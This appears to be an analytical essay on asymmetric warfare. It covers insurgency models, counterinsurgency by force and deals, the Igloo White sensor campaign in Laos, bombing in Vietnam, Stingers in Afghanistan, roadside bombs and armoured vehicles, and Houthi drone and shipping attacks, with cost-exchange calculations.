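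As a simplified example, suppose insurgents make up 1 percent of the population and the army's fire hits 100 people. If the army aims half its fire using good information and the rest at random, it hits about 50 insurgents and 50 civilians. The insurgency shrinks unless each civilian casualty produces about one recruit. If the army aims only a tenth of its fire using good information, it hits about 11 insurgents and 89 civilians, and one recruit for every eight civilian casualties is enough to replace the losses. Doubling the fire doubles both the insurgents' losses and their recruits, so it cannot turn a losing campaign into a winning one.

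Even good intelligence may only contain an insurgency, not defeat it, according to *Mathematical Model Shows Why Defeating Insurgent Groups Like Taliban is So Difficult* (2009), a research summary from INFORMS, the journal's publisher. The last insurgents are the hardest to find, and random fire is least likely to hit them.

The weakest part of such models is probably the assumption that harming more civilians always brings in more recruits. Aghaieebeiklavasani and Rokni Lamouki (2025), in *The planar Lanchester model of insurgent warfare*, explore other possibilities. Harm may produce almost no recruits until it passes some threshold, and recruitment may level off when few potential fighters remain. At high levels of violence, recruitment may even fall, because the army has cut the insurgents off from the population or because communities blame the insurgents for their suffering. In that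 case, a very brutal army might do better than a moderately brutal one.

These models also leave out most of what Mack describes, so although they are good evidence that hiding is valuable, they cannot show that it wins wars. Their armies fight until one side is gone, whereas real governments often stop much earlier and real soldiers may desert. Deitchman's b is fixed, but an army can change it by patrolling on foot or by frightening its informants away. The models also treat destroying the enemy as victory, whereas small groups in Aronson and colleagues' data could survive for years and still gain nothing politically.

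### Winning by force and by deals

Hazelton argues that governments have defeated insurgents through deals and force, rather than by winning popular support. In her account, successful governments made small concessions to rival leaders such as warlords and traditional rulers, who supplied fighters and information in return. They also used force on civilians to cut off the insurgents' food and other supplies, and attacked insurgent forces directly until they could not or would not fight on. Her argument contradicts the US Army and Marine Corps' 2006 field manual, which adopted a version of the popular-support view and advised soldiers to protect civilians and help provide services and better government.

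Her main case is Malaya, which many officers regard as a model of restraint and reform. Britain forced rural Chinese people into guarded "New Villages", and an official who inspected one in 1954 called it "bad in all respects". The insurgents had lost the ability to mount coordinated attacks by 1949, well before any reforms could have won people over. In 1957, British officials still found considerable discontent in the villages. In Dhofar, a region of Oman, local fighters who joined the government's side helped the sultan's army find insurgents and control civilians.

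El Salvador only partly fits Hazelton's theory. The government used great violence against civilians, but she found no deals with rival leaders. The army neither cut the insurgents off from the population nor defeated them, and the war ended in negotiations.

A larger problem is that Hazelton studied only governments that survived. France also used torture, forced resettlement and hundreds of thousands of troops in Algeria, and it lost. To show that brutality improves a state's chances, one would need to compare how brutal states were in the wars they won and the wars they lost. Hazelton says that neither force nor deals are sufficient alone, and that her book is an analysis and not a recommendation.

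Her theory overlaps with the information theory. Governments need information in both, but in hers they get the most valuable information from defectors and rival leaders, who know about divisions within the insurgency. A villager may know only where some fighters slept last night. Resettlement also lets an army avoid the identification problem with very little cooperation, though it requires a great deal of coercion. Once the army has forced civilians out of an area, it can treat anyone who remains as an enemy, and its area fire hits fewer bystanders.

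### Sri Lanka's victory in 2009

Sri Lanka is a useful test of Hazelton's theory because she did not build the theory on it and because the government won completely. In 2004 the Tamil Tigers' eastern commander, known as Karuna, broke away with several thousand fighters. Many of them went home, but others helped the army, which took control of the east in 2007. Karuna later became a member of parliament and a government minister. This was the kind of deal Hazelton describes. The government gave up little and gained the help of people who knew the Tigers from the inside.

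The Sri Lankan government used overwhelming force against the Tamil Tigers. In the first months of 2009, the army drove the remaining Tigers and many civilians into a shrinking strip of the north-eastern coast. It shelled areas where it had told civilians to gather, and the Tigers shot at people who tried to leave. A United Nations panel reported in 2011 that as many as 40,000 civilians may have died, a figure the government disputes. The army killed the Tigers' leader in May 2009, and the authorities then held more than a quarter of a million displaced Tamils in closed camps.

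The government's victory over the Tigers is strong evidence against any claim that a state must lose if it kills large numbers of civilians. It is weaker evidence that the killing caused the victory, because most of the other explanations also predicted that the government would win. The government was fighting at home and could not withdraw. The Tigers held towns and front lines with artillery, so in Arreguín-Toft's terms both sides were fighting directly. The Tigers were also losing outside support. The navy had sunk ships that carried their weapons, and bans by several foreign governments had made it harder for them to raise money among Tamils abroad.

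By 2009 the Tigers had also lost the main advantage of the guerrillas in Deitchman's model, because the army knew where they were, even if it could not or would not separate them from nearby civilians. Anger at the shelling could win the Tigers few new recruits, since the army had surrounded the area and they were already conscripting people inside it. An insurgency scattered across a country would have had more places to hide and more people to recruit. No armed Tamil group has seriously challenged the government since.

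## What did automated surveillance and bombing achieve in Vietnam and Laos?

During the Vietnam War, the United States made the first large attempt to use machines to find a hidden enemy. It was fighting communist insurgents in South Vietnam, known as the Viet Cong, and the regular army of North Vietnam, which backed them. Much of what both forces needed came south along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads, footpaths and waterways through the jungle of southern Laos.

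By 1966 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, had decided that bombing North Vietnam was not stopping this traffic. He turned to the Jasons, a group of university scientists who advised the Pentagon, and they proposed a barrier of mines and sensors. Troops would guard one part, which would run across Vietnam near the border between North and South. The other part would cross the trail in Laos and rely on aircraft to attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed the plan, and the military never finished the part in Vietnam. The part in Laos became Operation Igloo White, which ran from late 1967 to the end of 1972.

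General William Westmoreland, who commanded US forces in Vietnam until 1968, had thought the barrier "a noble idea" but highly theoretical. By October 1969 he was far more hopeful. In a speech printed as *Gen. Westmoreland on the Army of the Future*, he said his army had arrived in Vietnam with plenty of firepower and mobility but little ability to find the enemy. He said new sensors were changing that, and that "no more than 10 years should separate us from the automated battlefield". He expected computers to help locate and track enemy forces almost instantly by then, and the army to need far fewer soldiers to pin them down.

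### From sensor to bomb

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) describes a network of about 20,000 sensors, which aircraft dropped along the trail in strings of five or six. Most responded to sound or ground vibrations. Their batteries ran down after a few weeks, so aircrews had to keep dropping more. The signals were too weak to reach the base that processed them, so other aircraft circled day and night to relay them. The first relay planes carried 17 or 18 people each. Their replacement was a small plane designed to fly with or without a pilot, but it had a pilot on every operational flight.

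The signals went to Nakhon Phanom, an air base in Thailand, where two IBM computers matched them with the sensors' positions on an electronic map of the trail. A convoy set off one sensor after another, and the order and timing of the signals showed its direction and speed. If trucks took four minutes to cover the kilometre between two sensors, they were travelling at 15 kilometres an hour, and aircraft arriving five minutes later should look for them 1.25 kilometres past the second sensor. In good conditions, aircraft could arrive within those five minutes.

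Even if the trucks kept to the same road and speed, the prediction was only approximate. Brigadier General William Evans told reporters in 1971 that the sensors could not locate each truck precisely, so aircraft used weapons that covered the whole zone. In Deitchman's model, which distinguishes aimed fire from area fire, this was still area fire, though over a smaller area.

People still studied the computers' output and decided what to attack, but the mines that aircraft scattered on the roads went off without any further human decision.

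The predictions may not have led to many hits. *The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), the US Air Force's official history of the campaign, quotes Major General Alton Slay, who oversaw air operations in its last year. Slay doubted that anyone could prove "that we killed a single truck" with the night attacks that relied on sensor signals and plotted positions. The most successful weapon was the AC-130 gunship, which the air force credited with 12,741 of the roughly 21,000 trucks it claimed in 1970–71. Gunship crews found most of their targets with the aircraft's own night cameras and infrared sensors, without help from Nakhon Phanom.

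### Counting trucks

The air force measured its success mainly by the number of trucks it destroyed or damaged. Few people outside the campaign accepted its figures. Senate staff wrote in 1971 that most US officials, including air force officers, discounted them by about 30 percent. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency discounted them by 75 percent.

| Dry season | Trucks claimed | After a 30% discount | After a 75% discount |
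|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–69 | 6,000 | 4,200 | 1,500 |
| 1969–70 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,500 |
| 1970–71 | 20,000 | 14,000 | 5,000 |

*Claims and discounts from Air & Space Forces Magazine. The last two columns apply the discounts to the claims.*

The claim for 1970–71 was far larger than the US embassy's estimate of all the trucks in North Vietnam. Analysts at Nakhon Phanom thought only about 3,375 trucks were working on the trail at any time, and North Vietnam had imported fewer than 6,000 a year from 1968 to 1970. When gunship crews videotaped their attacks, interpreters could confirm no more than half of the reported hits, partly because explosions blinded the cameras. One unit commander suspected the airmen who spotted targets were telling their superiors what they wanted to hear.

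The total claimed could exceed the size of the fleet, since mechanics could repair a damaged truck and an aircraft could hit it again. About half of the trucks claimed in 1970–71 were only damaged. The air force historian Eduard Mark has defended the claims because North Vietnam imported roughly as many trucks as the air force said it had destroyed. This is weak evidence because, as Nalty points out, North Vietnam was preparing an offensive for 1972 and would have ordered more trucks anyway. Most of the Soviet trucks ordered in 1971 arrived at least six weeks before the offensive began.

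Estimates of how much cargo got through varied even more. The United States had automated much of its surveillance but had not found a reliable way to measure the results. The Seventh Air Force, which ran the campaign, first reported that less than 12 percent of the cargo entering Laos in 1970–71 reached its destination. Its former commander, William Momyer, later put the share at about a quarter. Thomas Thayer, who had analysed the war for the Pentagon, thought more than two thirds of what started down the trail arrived. George Keegan, the Seventh Air Force's intelligence chief in 1968–69, said bombing could impede perhaps 10 to 15 percent.

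Setting up the system cost slightly more than $2 billion, including $450 million for laser-guided bombs and changes to aircraft. Nalty puts the running costs at about $200 million a year, but elsewhere writes that they eventually at least matched the setup cost, which would imply a higher yearly figure. Neither estimate appears to include the bombing itself, and aircraft flew about 77,000 combat and reconnaissance missions in 1970–71 alone.

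A cost-exchange ratio for the campaign would mean little even if the truck counts were accurate, because the Soviet Union, China and other allies supplied the trucks and bore most of their cost. North Vietnam's losses were mainly people, and it tried to limit these by letting drivers abandon their trucks under attack. The drivers' skill and knowledge of the route were harder to replace than the trucks.

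The campaign was at least safer for American aircrews than bombing North Vietnam. The air force had lost 541 aircraft over the North, and less than a third as many were lost in the campaign's dry-season operations.

### Keeping the trail open

Thousands of North Vietnamese soldiers and local labourers hid the Ho Chi Minh Trail under jungle cover, repaired bomb damage and built detours around blocked sections. Even at the height of the bombing, they added one or two miles of road a day. They destroyed some sensors and set off others to produce false reports. Anti-aircraft fire brought down more than 150 aircraft over four dry seasons and forced many others to search from higher up, where they could see less.

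Some of the gaps North Vietnam exploited came from American routines. Every dry season, aircraft bombed nearly the same narrow points on the road, so North Vietnam knew where to station repair crews and guns. American commanders also scheduled daytime flights to return when the ground crews changed shifts, which left a few hours before the night patrols arrived. Convoys moved during those hours.

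On 30 March 1972, North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks and heavy artillery. Some forces crossed the border directly, and others attacked from bases along the trail. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, tanks had come all the way down the trail without the system detecting them. General Lucius Clay, the air force commander in the Pacific, asked his analysts how they had missed so much equipment. One of them, C. V. Sturdevant, replied that the sensors covered only the known roads and that much of the equipment had probably come by other routes.

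Enough supplies got through for North Vietnam to launch a major offensive, but the invasion does not show how many the bombing had stopped. Herman Gilster, who had analysed the campaign for the air force, suggested that North Vietnam might have attacked because its stocks in the South were dwindling. That is possible, but a shortage would also have been a good reason to wait, and throughout the campaign North Vietnam could reduce the fighting whenever supplies ran low.

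North Vietnam lost much of this freedom once it committed its army to continuous battle. Its troops used up supplies quickly at the front while American aircraft attacked ports, railways and roads in the North. Nalty argues that bombing supply lines could succeed only when ground fighting also forced the enemy to use up its supplies. The offensive did not conquer the South, and North Vietnam did not win the war until 1975.

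### Would better sensors have been enough?

Many of the system's failures came from the sensors. Wind, thunder and frogs caused false alarms. The standard vibration sensor could detect a person walking up to 165 feet away, but rainforest reduced that range by up to 40 percent. Jets could not always drop sensors in the right place, and planners had to know about a road before they could monitor it. The network of roads and trails may eventually have reached 12,000 miles. Troops often travelled on separate paths, which the system barely covered until the last months of the campaign.

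The sensors were more useful at Khe Sanh, a Marine base that North Vietnamese forces besieged in early 1968. The military diverted sensors from the barrier to the base, and even the Marines, who had opposed the barrier, agreed that the sensors tracked the enemy well. The defenders had a fixed position to protect and could assume that anyone approaching was hostile.

On the trail, commanders similarly assumed that all traffic was the enemy's, partly because they believed that civilians loyal to the Laotian government had fled. This let them avoid the problem of identifying traffic without solving it. When the military considered using the sensors to monitor a ceasefire, Clay objected that the sensors could not tell friendly, enemy and neutral traffic apart.

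Most senators did not know that the sensor programme existed until Senator William Proxmire criticised it in the summer of 1970. He warned that the sensors could not distinguish soldiers from women and children. A subcommittee held three days of closed hearings that November, and a critical article in the Oregon Daily Emerald (1972) quotes from the testimony. Senator Barry Goldwater said that the technology might be "one of the greatest steps forward in warfare since gunpowder". Major General John Deane acknowledged that commanders had to rely on what they knew about the positions of friendly forces unless a microphone picked up voices that identified the enemy, but he believed that they would hold their fire if in doubt. Major Jerry Hudson said that interpreters had replaced the term "false alarm" with "non targetable activation".

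The subcommittee found that Congress had appropriated $3.25 billion for the wider electronic battlefield programme, which included sensors for ground troops. Because the programme was secret, it had grown with little debate about whether it worked.

Even with perfect sensors, the United States would have needed enough aircraft to attack everything they detected, and weapons that could hit trucks at night through haze and anti-aircraft fire. Nalty also reports Thayer's estimate that only about one twentieth of North Vietnam's imports started down the trail. The forces in the South needed so little that they could keep fighting even after heavy supply losses, and their allies could replace the lost equipment. Better detection would probably have done more to prevent an offensive with tanks and artillery, which need large amounts of fuel and ammunition, than to end a guerrilla war.

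Ground troops might have blocked the trail more effectively. Westmoreland later said four divisions could have done it, but he never received permission to try. In February 1971, a South Vietnamese force of about 17,000 entered Laos with American air support to destroy supplies and disrupt the route. It withdrew after six weeks, with about 45 percent of its soldiers killed, wounded or missing. President Nixon said on television the operation had cut traffic south of the battle area by "perhaps 75 percent", while his commanders in Vietnam claimed 20 percent. After the troops left, sensors recorded slightly more traffic heading south than before the attack.

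North Vietnam was a state with powerful allies, so its success on the Ho Chi Minh Trail is only indirect evidence about armed groups. A group without a sponsor could not have replaced thousands of trucks. But it might not have needed them if it could get food and recruits from nearby villages.

### Bombing hamlets by score

American and allied aircraft also bombed inhabited areas of South Vietnam, where their crews could not treat everyone as an enemy. The US military tracked the struggle for the countryside through the Hamlet Evaluation System, which regularly rated the security of hamlets across the country. Researchers have since used the ratings to study what happened in bombed areas.

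*Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas, 2011) found that bombing shifted control of individual hamlets towards the Viet Cong. The study used the system's five-point scale and records of hamlets bombed in September 1969 (*Study Aerial Bombing Ineffective for U.S. in Vietnam Conflict*, The Cornell Daily Sun, 2011). Because planners may have bombed places the government was already losing, the researchers matched bombed hamlets with similar ones that escaped bombing. Matching removes only the differences that researchers can measure, so they also used instrumental variables, which rely on something that influenced where bombs fell but did not otherwise affect who controlled a hamlet.

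*Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2018) estimated the effects of bombing by comparing hamlets with similar security scores that a computer had rounded differently. The computer combined the answers to 169 questions about security, politics and the economy into a score from 1, very insecure, to 5, very secure. Planners used the rounded scores to help decide where to bomb. A hamlet that scored 2.49 was rounded to 2 and one that scored 2.51 was rounded to 3, so the first was more likely to be bombed even though the two were almost equally secure.

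Invented numbers can illustrate the calculation. Suppose that aircraft bombed 30 percent of the hamlets just below a rounding threshold and 20 percent of those just above it, and that the Viet Cong were later active in 42 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second. The extra 10 percentage points of bombing would have produced an extra 2 points of Viet Cong activity. Dividing 2 by 10 gives 0.2, so bombing a hamlet would have raised the chance of Viet Cong activity there by 20 percentage points. The estimate is valid only if rounding affected the hamlets through bombing alone, and not, for example, by changing where the government sent aid.

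Dell and Querubin found that bombing increased the Viet Cong's military and political activity, weakened local government and reduced participation in non-communist civic groups. These results are some of the best support for the assumption in Kress and Szechtman's recruitment model that hitting civilians can strengthen an insurgency. However, the Viet Cong could also have gained because officials fled or local organisations collapsed, even if few villagers changed their minds. The estimates apply most directly to hamlets near the thresholds and do not show that bombing helped the communist side everywhere. Bombing clearly hurt the North Vietnamese army when it fought in the open in 1972.

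The scoring system could also make a mistake worse. If bombing made a hamlet less secure, its next score would fall, and planners would have more reason to bomb it again. More accurate answers to the 169 questions would not have broken this cycle, because the score measured a hamlet's security, not whether bombing would improve it. The score also did not identify the fighters within a hamlet. Modern targeting software can propose individual people or buildings, but a strike on the correct location can still harm the neighbours.

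Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets on either side of a boundary between two military regions. The US Marines, who led the effort in the northern region, focused more on living among villagers and working with local militias. The US Army, to the south, relied more on overwhelming firepower. Insurgents attacked more often on the Army's side, and people there had worse opinions of the United States and the South Vietnamese government.

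This comparison of the Army and the Marines, like that of the two American divisions in Iraq, cannot fully separate the effects of strategy from those of other differences between the forces. Dell and Querubin say only that the Army's strategy "plausibly" caused the worse results. In a brief on their research, they leave open whether an approach like the Marines' serves American aims better than not intervening at all.

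## When can a cheap weapon cancel an expensive one?

A cheap weapon can cancel an expensive one if it takes away something the other side's way of fighting depends on and the other side can't quickly counter it. The effect may be brief or lasting. Soviet pilots in Afghanistan adapted to the Stinger missile in less than a year, but the US military spent years and tens of billions of dollars trying to counter roadside bombs, and insurgents kept using them. Even a lasting effect decides a war only if the side with the expensive weapons would rather stop fighting than accept further losses.

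### Stingers against Soviet aircraft

By early 1983 the Soviet Union had 500 to 600 helicopters in Afghanistan, according to *The Cobra and the Mongoose* (Kunkle, 2023). At least 200 were heavily armoured Mi-24 gunships. Helicopters escorted convoys, supplied besieged garrisons and landed troops behind the mujahideen, the Afghan fighters resisting the occupation. The mujahideen had heavy machine guns and an older missile, the SA-7, which by Kunkle's figures had about a 3 percent chance of bringing down an aircraft.

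In September 1986 the Afghan mujahideen began using the American-made Stinger, a heat-seeking missile that one person can carry. On the first day they reportedly fired five and destroyed three Mi-24 helicopters.

Sources disagree about how well the Stinger did after that. Pakistan's intelligence service, which distributed the missiles, counted 187 firings by August 1987 and said that 75 percent, or about 140, hit an aircraft. The military history site Weapons and Warfare repeats a claim that 340 firings brought down 269 aircraft, a success rate of 79 percent. But the site also gives 269 as the total number of Soviet aircraft lost after the Stinger arrived, which would mean that machine guns, accidents and attacks on airfields destroyed none. Kunkle puts the missile's chance of downing an aircraft at roughly 20 percent. *Stinger missiles in Afghanistan* argues that people exaggerated the Stinger's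 effectiveness, much as they did the Patriot's in the 1991 Gulf War.

The lower figure is easier to believe. Pakistani intelligence also estimated that by the summer of 1987 the mujahideen were downing 1.5 aircraft a day with all their weapons. At that rate, they would have downed 446 aircraft, Russia's official count of Soviet losses for the whole war, in about ten months. Some of the aircraft belonged to the Afghan government, but probably not enough to explain the difference. Pakistan also wanted the missiles to keep coming, so it had a reason to overcount, much as the US Air Force did with trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail.

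Stinger missiles usually missed, but they still changed how pilots flew. Soviet jets moved above the missile's range of about 10,000 feet, where they bombed less accurately, and Soviet soldiers mocked the pilots as "kosmonauts". Helicopter crews flew very low, cut back their operations and left many of the riskier missions to the Afghan air force. A Soviet doctor recalled that helicopters had evacuated all the wounded until 1987, when the missiles ended this. In the winter of 1983–84, Soviet scouts had found that 80 percent of the movements they detected on the routes from Pakistan took place at night, but by early 1988 supply caravans were travelling in daylight.

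The Stinger explains at most part of the helicopters' retreat. Their number fell from about 600 in 1982 to 350 in 1985, before any Stingers arrived, and then only to 275 by February 1988.

The Soviet military adapted quickly. Its commandos captured several Stingers early in 1987, and its helicopters soon carried missile warning systems, better decoy flares and equipment that masked the heat of their engines. Kunkle dates the missile's best period from September 1986 to the summer of 1987. The Soviets lost fewer than 50 aircraft in 1988, although they were also withdrawing troops that year and needed to fly less. The lasting drawback of adapting was poorer support for soldiers on the ground.

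The mujahideen got their Stinger missiles for free, but no armed group could have made one. The United States agreed to send 1,000 to 1,200 a year and lost track of many of them. In the 1990s the CIA set aside $65 million to buy back leftover Stingers because it feared someone would fire one at an airliner, but an estimated 300 to 600 remained in the region.

### Did the Stinger end the Soviet war?

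*Afghanistan and The Stinger Myth* (The Diplomat, 2015) notes that many former American Cold War hawks believe the Stinger missile forced the Soviet Union out of Afghanistan. The political scientist Alan Kuperman made the best-known case against this belief in 1999, and Kunkle relies heavily on his argument.

The case against crediting the Stinger with the Soviet decision to leave Afghanistan rests mainly on dates. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985 and began pressing for a settlement more than eighteen months before the missile arrived, according to *Afghanistan and the End of the Cold War*. On 13 November 1986 he told the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's inner circle, that the troops should be out within two years. The mujahideen had been firing Stingers for seven weeks by then, but nobody at the meeting mentioned them. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev said that Soviet soldiers had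 conquered every piece of Afghan land but the authorities could not hold it afterwards. The Soviets had faced that problem since the war began. Gorbachev also wanted to put money and attention into reform at home.

Pakistani intelligence officers continued to call the Stinger the turning point, as did Milton Bearden, who ran the CIA's operation from Pakistan. Their view fits what they could see at the time, when the mujahideen seemed to be losing, the missiles came, and the Soviets left. A better reply to Kuperman is that, even if his dates are right, leaders often decide to end a war and then put it off. Gorbachev might have been tempted to do so if his helicopters had still been able to cut the supply routes from Pakistan, which the Soviet force was too small to cut on the ground.

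This is possible, but the later record doesn't support it well. The last Soviet troops left in February 1989, even though countermeasures had already brought the danger to helicopters back to roughly its earlier level. Kuperman seems to be right about the decision to withdraw, although the missile clearly helped the mujahideen move and fight in 1987. The Afghan government faced the same missiles and had nowhere to withdraw to. It survived until April 1992, a few months after Soviet aid stopped.

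### Roadside bombs against the US military

After 2003, insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan relied on homemade bombs known as improvised explosive devices (IEDs). These bombs caused 60 percent of American deaths in Iraq and half of those in Afghanistan, more than 3,500 in total, according to *How the IED Won* (Shell, 2017). Shell served in both wars as a US Navy bomb disposal officer.

In 2006 the Pentagon created the Joint IED Defeat Organization to make bombs so costly and risky to use that insurgents would turn to something else. Congress had given the agency over $18 billion by early 2012, according to *Warfighter Support* (2012), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Armoured trucks cost more. Diplomatic Courier's *Morbid Math* puts the programme for the heaviest, the Mine Resistant Ambush Protected vehicles (MRAPs), at $45 billion for 27,000 vehicles.

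Some of the countermeasures worked. Troops found and cleared 40 percent of bombs early in the wars and 60 percent by the end of 2011. In Iraq, armour and jamming helped raise the number of attacks it took to cause one casualty from five to 20. In Afghanistan, where more soldiers later patrolled on foot, that number fell from 14 to 11 by 2010.

The largest improvements came when the wider war changed. Attacks in Iraq fell sharply from June 2007, after more US troops had arrived and as Sunni tribesmen turned against the insurgents. Over eighteen months, the agency also supported raids that killed or captured 691 people it described as high-value terrorists, and Shell admits that the effect of those raids is hard to separate from that of the other changes. In Afghanistan, coalition casualties fell when local forces took over the fighting. But bomb attacks on Afghan forces rose 124 percent in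 2012, so much of the danger had passed to people with less protection.

Even bombs that killed nobody could weaken the army. To avoid bombs, soldiers drove fast in massive vehicles or left the roads and ploughed through farmers' fields, which could add to the isolation from local people that Lyall and Wilson blame for states' defeats.

### What did the armour buy?

The US Army began replacing its light vehicles in Iraq with medium ones in late 2005, and its medium vehicles with heavy ones in late 2007, more than four years after the invasion, according to slides that accompanied Rohlfs and Sullivan (2010), *The Cost-Effectiveness of the Army’s Medium and Heavy Tactical Wheeled Vehicles*.

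The fuller study, Rohlfs and Sullivan (2011), *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas U.S. Army Operations*, covered about a fifth of the army's battalions in the country over 71 months. It estimated how each unit's monthly deaths changed with its mix of vehicles, controlling for the month, the province and lasting differences between units.

| Vehicle | Purchase price | Cost of a three-year deployment |
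|---|---|---|
| Light | About $50,000 | $143,000 |
| Medium | $170,000 | $345,000 |
| Heavy | $600,000 | $780,000 |

*Prices from Rohlfs and Sullivan. The last column includes transport, fuel and maintenance.*

For infantry units, replacing light vehicles with medium ones cost between $1.1 million and $24.6 million per life saved, depending on what the analysis held constant. The two economists prefer the estimates that compare each unit with itself over time, which were $1.1 million, $1.8 million and $9.1 million. They judged a policy worthwhile if it cost less than $7.5 million per life saved, a threshold economists commonly used for safety decisions. *The MRAP*, an article on the programme, quotes their simpler summary of one life saved for every seven medium vehicles. At an extra $202,000 per vehicle, that is about $1.4 million per life, which agrees with the lower estimates.

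Heavy vehicles did not clearly save more lives than medium ones. Support units gained little or nothing from either type. Armoured and cavalry units appeared to lose more soldiers after the change, perhaps because they began using the new trucks instead of tanks and other tracked vehicles.

The result for heavy vehicles is weaker than it seems because they arrived after Iraq had become much calmer. The units that received them had casualties on about a quarter as many days as the average unit in the data, so there were few deaths to prevent. When Rohlfs and Sullivan adjusted roughly for this, the estimated cost fell to between $1.4 million and $4.1 million per life saved. The vehicles may have been worth buying if they had arrived earlier.

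The Pentagon rejected the findings. It said troops in MRAPs were 14 times more likely to survive an explosion than those in Humvees, the older standard vehicle (Breaking Defense, 2012). Robert Gates, the defence secretary who had pushed the programme, insists in *Pentagon lowers the estimate of lives saved by MRAPs* that the vehicles saved "thousands of lives and limbs". The military had once estimated that they saved as many as 40,000 people, over ten times the number of Americans whom the bombs killed in both wars. Later data put the number saved in Afghanistan at just over 2,000, according to The Gazette.

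Franz Gayl, another critic of the study, wanted researchers to compare vehicles attack by attack. In *A comment on evaluating the cost-effectiveness of armored tactical wheeled vehicles* (2013), Rohlfs and Sullivan agree that a heavy vehicle is the safest when a bomb goes off, but object that people on both sides change their behaviour. Insurgents may attack soldiers on foot instead, and crews who feel safer may take more risks. A unit can therefore lose nearly as many soldiers even though the vehicle greatly reduces deaths per attack. Counting all of a unit's deaths is the better test of a policy, but it needs far more data, and most of the estimates were imprecise.

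### Working out a cost-exchange ratio

According to Shell, a $265 bomb could disable a $525,000 armoured vehicle, a cost-exchange ratio of about 0.0005.

That assumes every bomb works. Shell's figures for attacks per casualty suggest a more realistic range, although they are for people, not vehicles.

| Bombs used per vehicle disabled | Attacker's cost | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $265 | 0.0005 |
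| 5 | $1,325 | 0.0025 |
| 20 | $5,300 | 0.01 |
| About 1,980 | $525,000 | 1 |

*Calculated from Shell's prices.*

The US military made its soldiers four times harder to hurt, which was a large achievement. But even at 20 bombs per vehicle, the insurgents would have spent only a hundredth of the value of what they destroyed. To break even, the military would have had to defeat all but one of nearly 2,000 bombs.

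The inputs are uncertain. LAist reported an estimate of about $30 per bomb, which would make every ratio in the table about nine times smaller. But mechanics could repair many disabled vehicles, so the loss was often well under $525,000. The calculation also leaves out the soldiers inside the vehicle and the people who made and placed the bombs, some of whom died or went to prison.

### Houthi strikes on Saudi Arabia and the Emirates

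Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates intervened in Yemen in March 2015 to drive back the Houthis and restore the government they had overthrown. The Houthis first fired captured rockets and missiles, then used Iranian parts and training to build up a force of drones that could reach far into Saudi Arabia. Between 2015 and 2022 they launched roughly 1,000 rocket or missile attacks and more than 350 drone strikes. By 2022 drones accounted for nearly 90 percent of their strikes.

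The most damaging attack of the period briefly halved Saudi oil output in September 2019. The Houthis claimed responsibility, but United Nations investigators concluded that the group had not launched the attack, and the United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran. The attack is therefore poor evidence of what an armed group can do alone.

Saudi Arabia shot down many of the Houthi drones and missiles, often with Patriot interceptors that cost several million dollars each. It could afford the interceptors, but by late 2021 it was running short of them and asking Washington and Saudi Arabia's neighbours for more. In January 2022, soon after Emirati-backed Yemeni fighters had pushed the Houthis out of a southern province, a Houthi attack on Abu Dhabi killed three people. The two sides in Yemen agreed a truce that April.

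In 2023 Saudi Arabia restored relations with Iran, and The New York Times reported that an Iranian promise to stop attacks on the kingdom was decisive. The strikes therefore probably helped change Saudi policy, along with a stalled ground war, American pressure and the kingdom's wish to attract investors. Saudi Arabia could also stop fighting because the war was in another country. Drones did much less to sway the Houthis' Yemeni enemies, who didn't have that option. The Houthis tried for most of 2021 to take the city of Marib, but failed and lost an enormous number of fighters.

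### The Red Sea and the truce of May 2025

In November 2023, after the war in Gaza began, the Houthis started attacking merchant ships in and near the Red Sea, saying they were acting in support of the Palestinians. They attacked about 100 ships over the next year, sank two and seized one. Within weeks of the first attacks, most large container lines began to sail around Africa instead, which took longer and used more fuel. Traffic through the Suez Canal fell by more than half. The Houthis could cause this without defeating a navy, because owners and insurers only had to believe that the next ship might be hit.

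No Houthi weapon is known to have hit an American warship, but US Navy destroyers often fired missiles costing about $2 million at drones worth a small fraction of that. The United States took about a year to start regularly using cheaper defenses, such as guided rockets fired from jets, which cost perhaps a fiftieth as much.

Neither shooting down drones nor the air strikes that the United States and Britain began in January 2024 brought the ships back. In March 2025 the United States began a much heavier campaign, which struck about 1,000 targets in under two months and reportedly cost more than $1 billion. The strikes killed dozens of civilians. The Houthis kept firing and shot down seven Reaper drones, each worth around $30 million.

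On 6 May 2025 President Trump announced a truce that Oman had brokered. The United States would stop bombing the Houthis, and they would stop attacking American ships. The Houthis made no promise about other countries' ships, and in July they sank two more and killed several sailors. They also continued to attack Israel, and in August Israeli aircraft killed the head of the Houthi government and several ministers.

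The Houthis stopped attacking ships after the Gaza ceasefire of October 2025. At the start of 2026 they still governed the capital and most of Yemen's north-west, and Suez traffic remained well below its earlier level. The coalition against them was divided. In December, southern separatists backed by the United Arab Emirates had seized territory from other members of the coalition. Saudi aircraft had struck a shipment meant for the separatists, and the UAE had said it would withdraw its last troops.

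Neither side got all it wanted from the truce. The United States protected its own ships but did not reopen the route for everyone. The Houthis kept their weapons but lost a good deal of equipment and parts of their ports and main airport. Cheap drones and missiles had made the sea expensive to use, but they could not give the Houthis control of it.

### Why a bad ratio may not matter

A rich state can spend more than its attacker on every exchange and still keep fighting. Suppose an armed group spends $10 million a year on attacks with a cost-exchange ratio of 0.01. The attacks cost the state $10 million / 0.01, or $1 billion a year. A government willing to spend $3 billion a year can go on indefinitely, while one willing to spend only $500 million has to find a better defence or give up. In general, the state can hold out as long as the ratio is larger than the group's budget divided by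 what the state is willing to spend.

The state's willingness to spend depends on what it has at stake, as Mack argued about big nations in small wars. Israel has for years fired interceptors costing tens of thousands of dollars at rockets costing hundreds, because the rockets were falling on its own towns. An interceptor is also cheap compared with losing a $2 billion warship with 300 people aboard, so the price of the drone is almost irrelevant to a defender deciding whether to fire.

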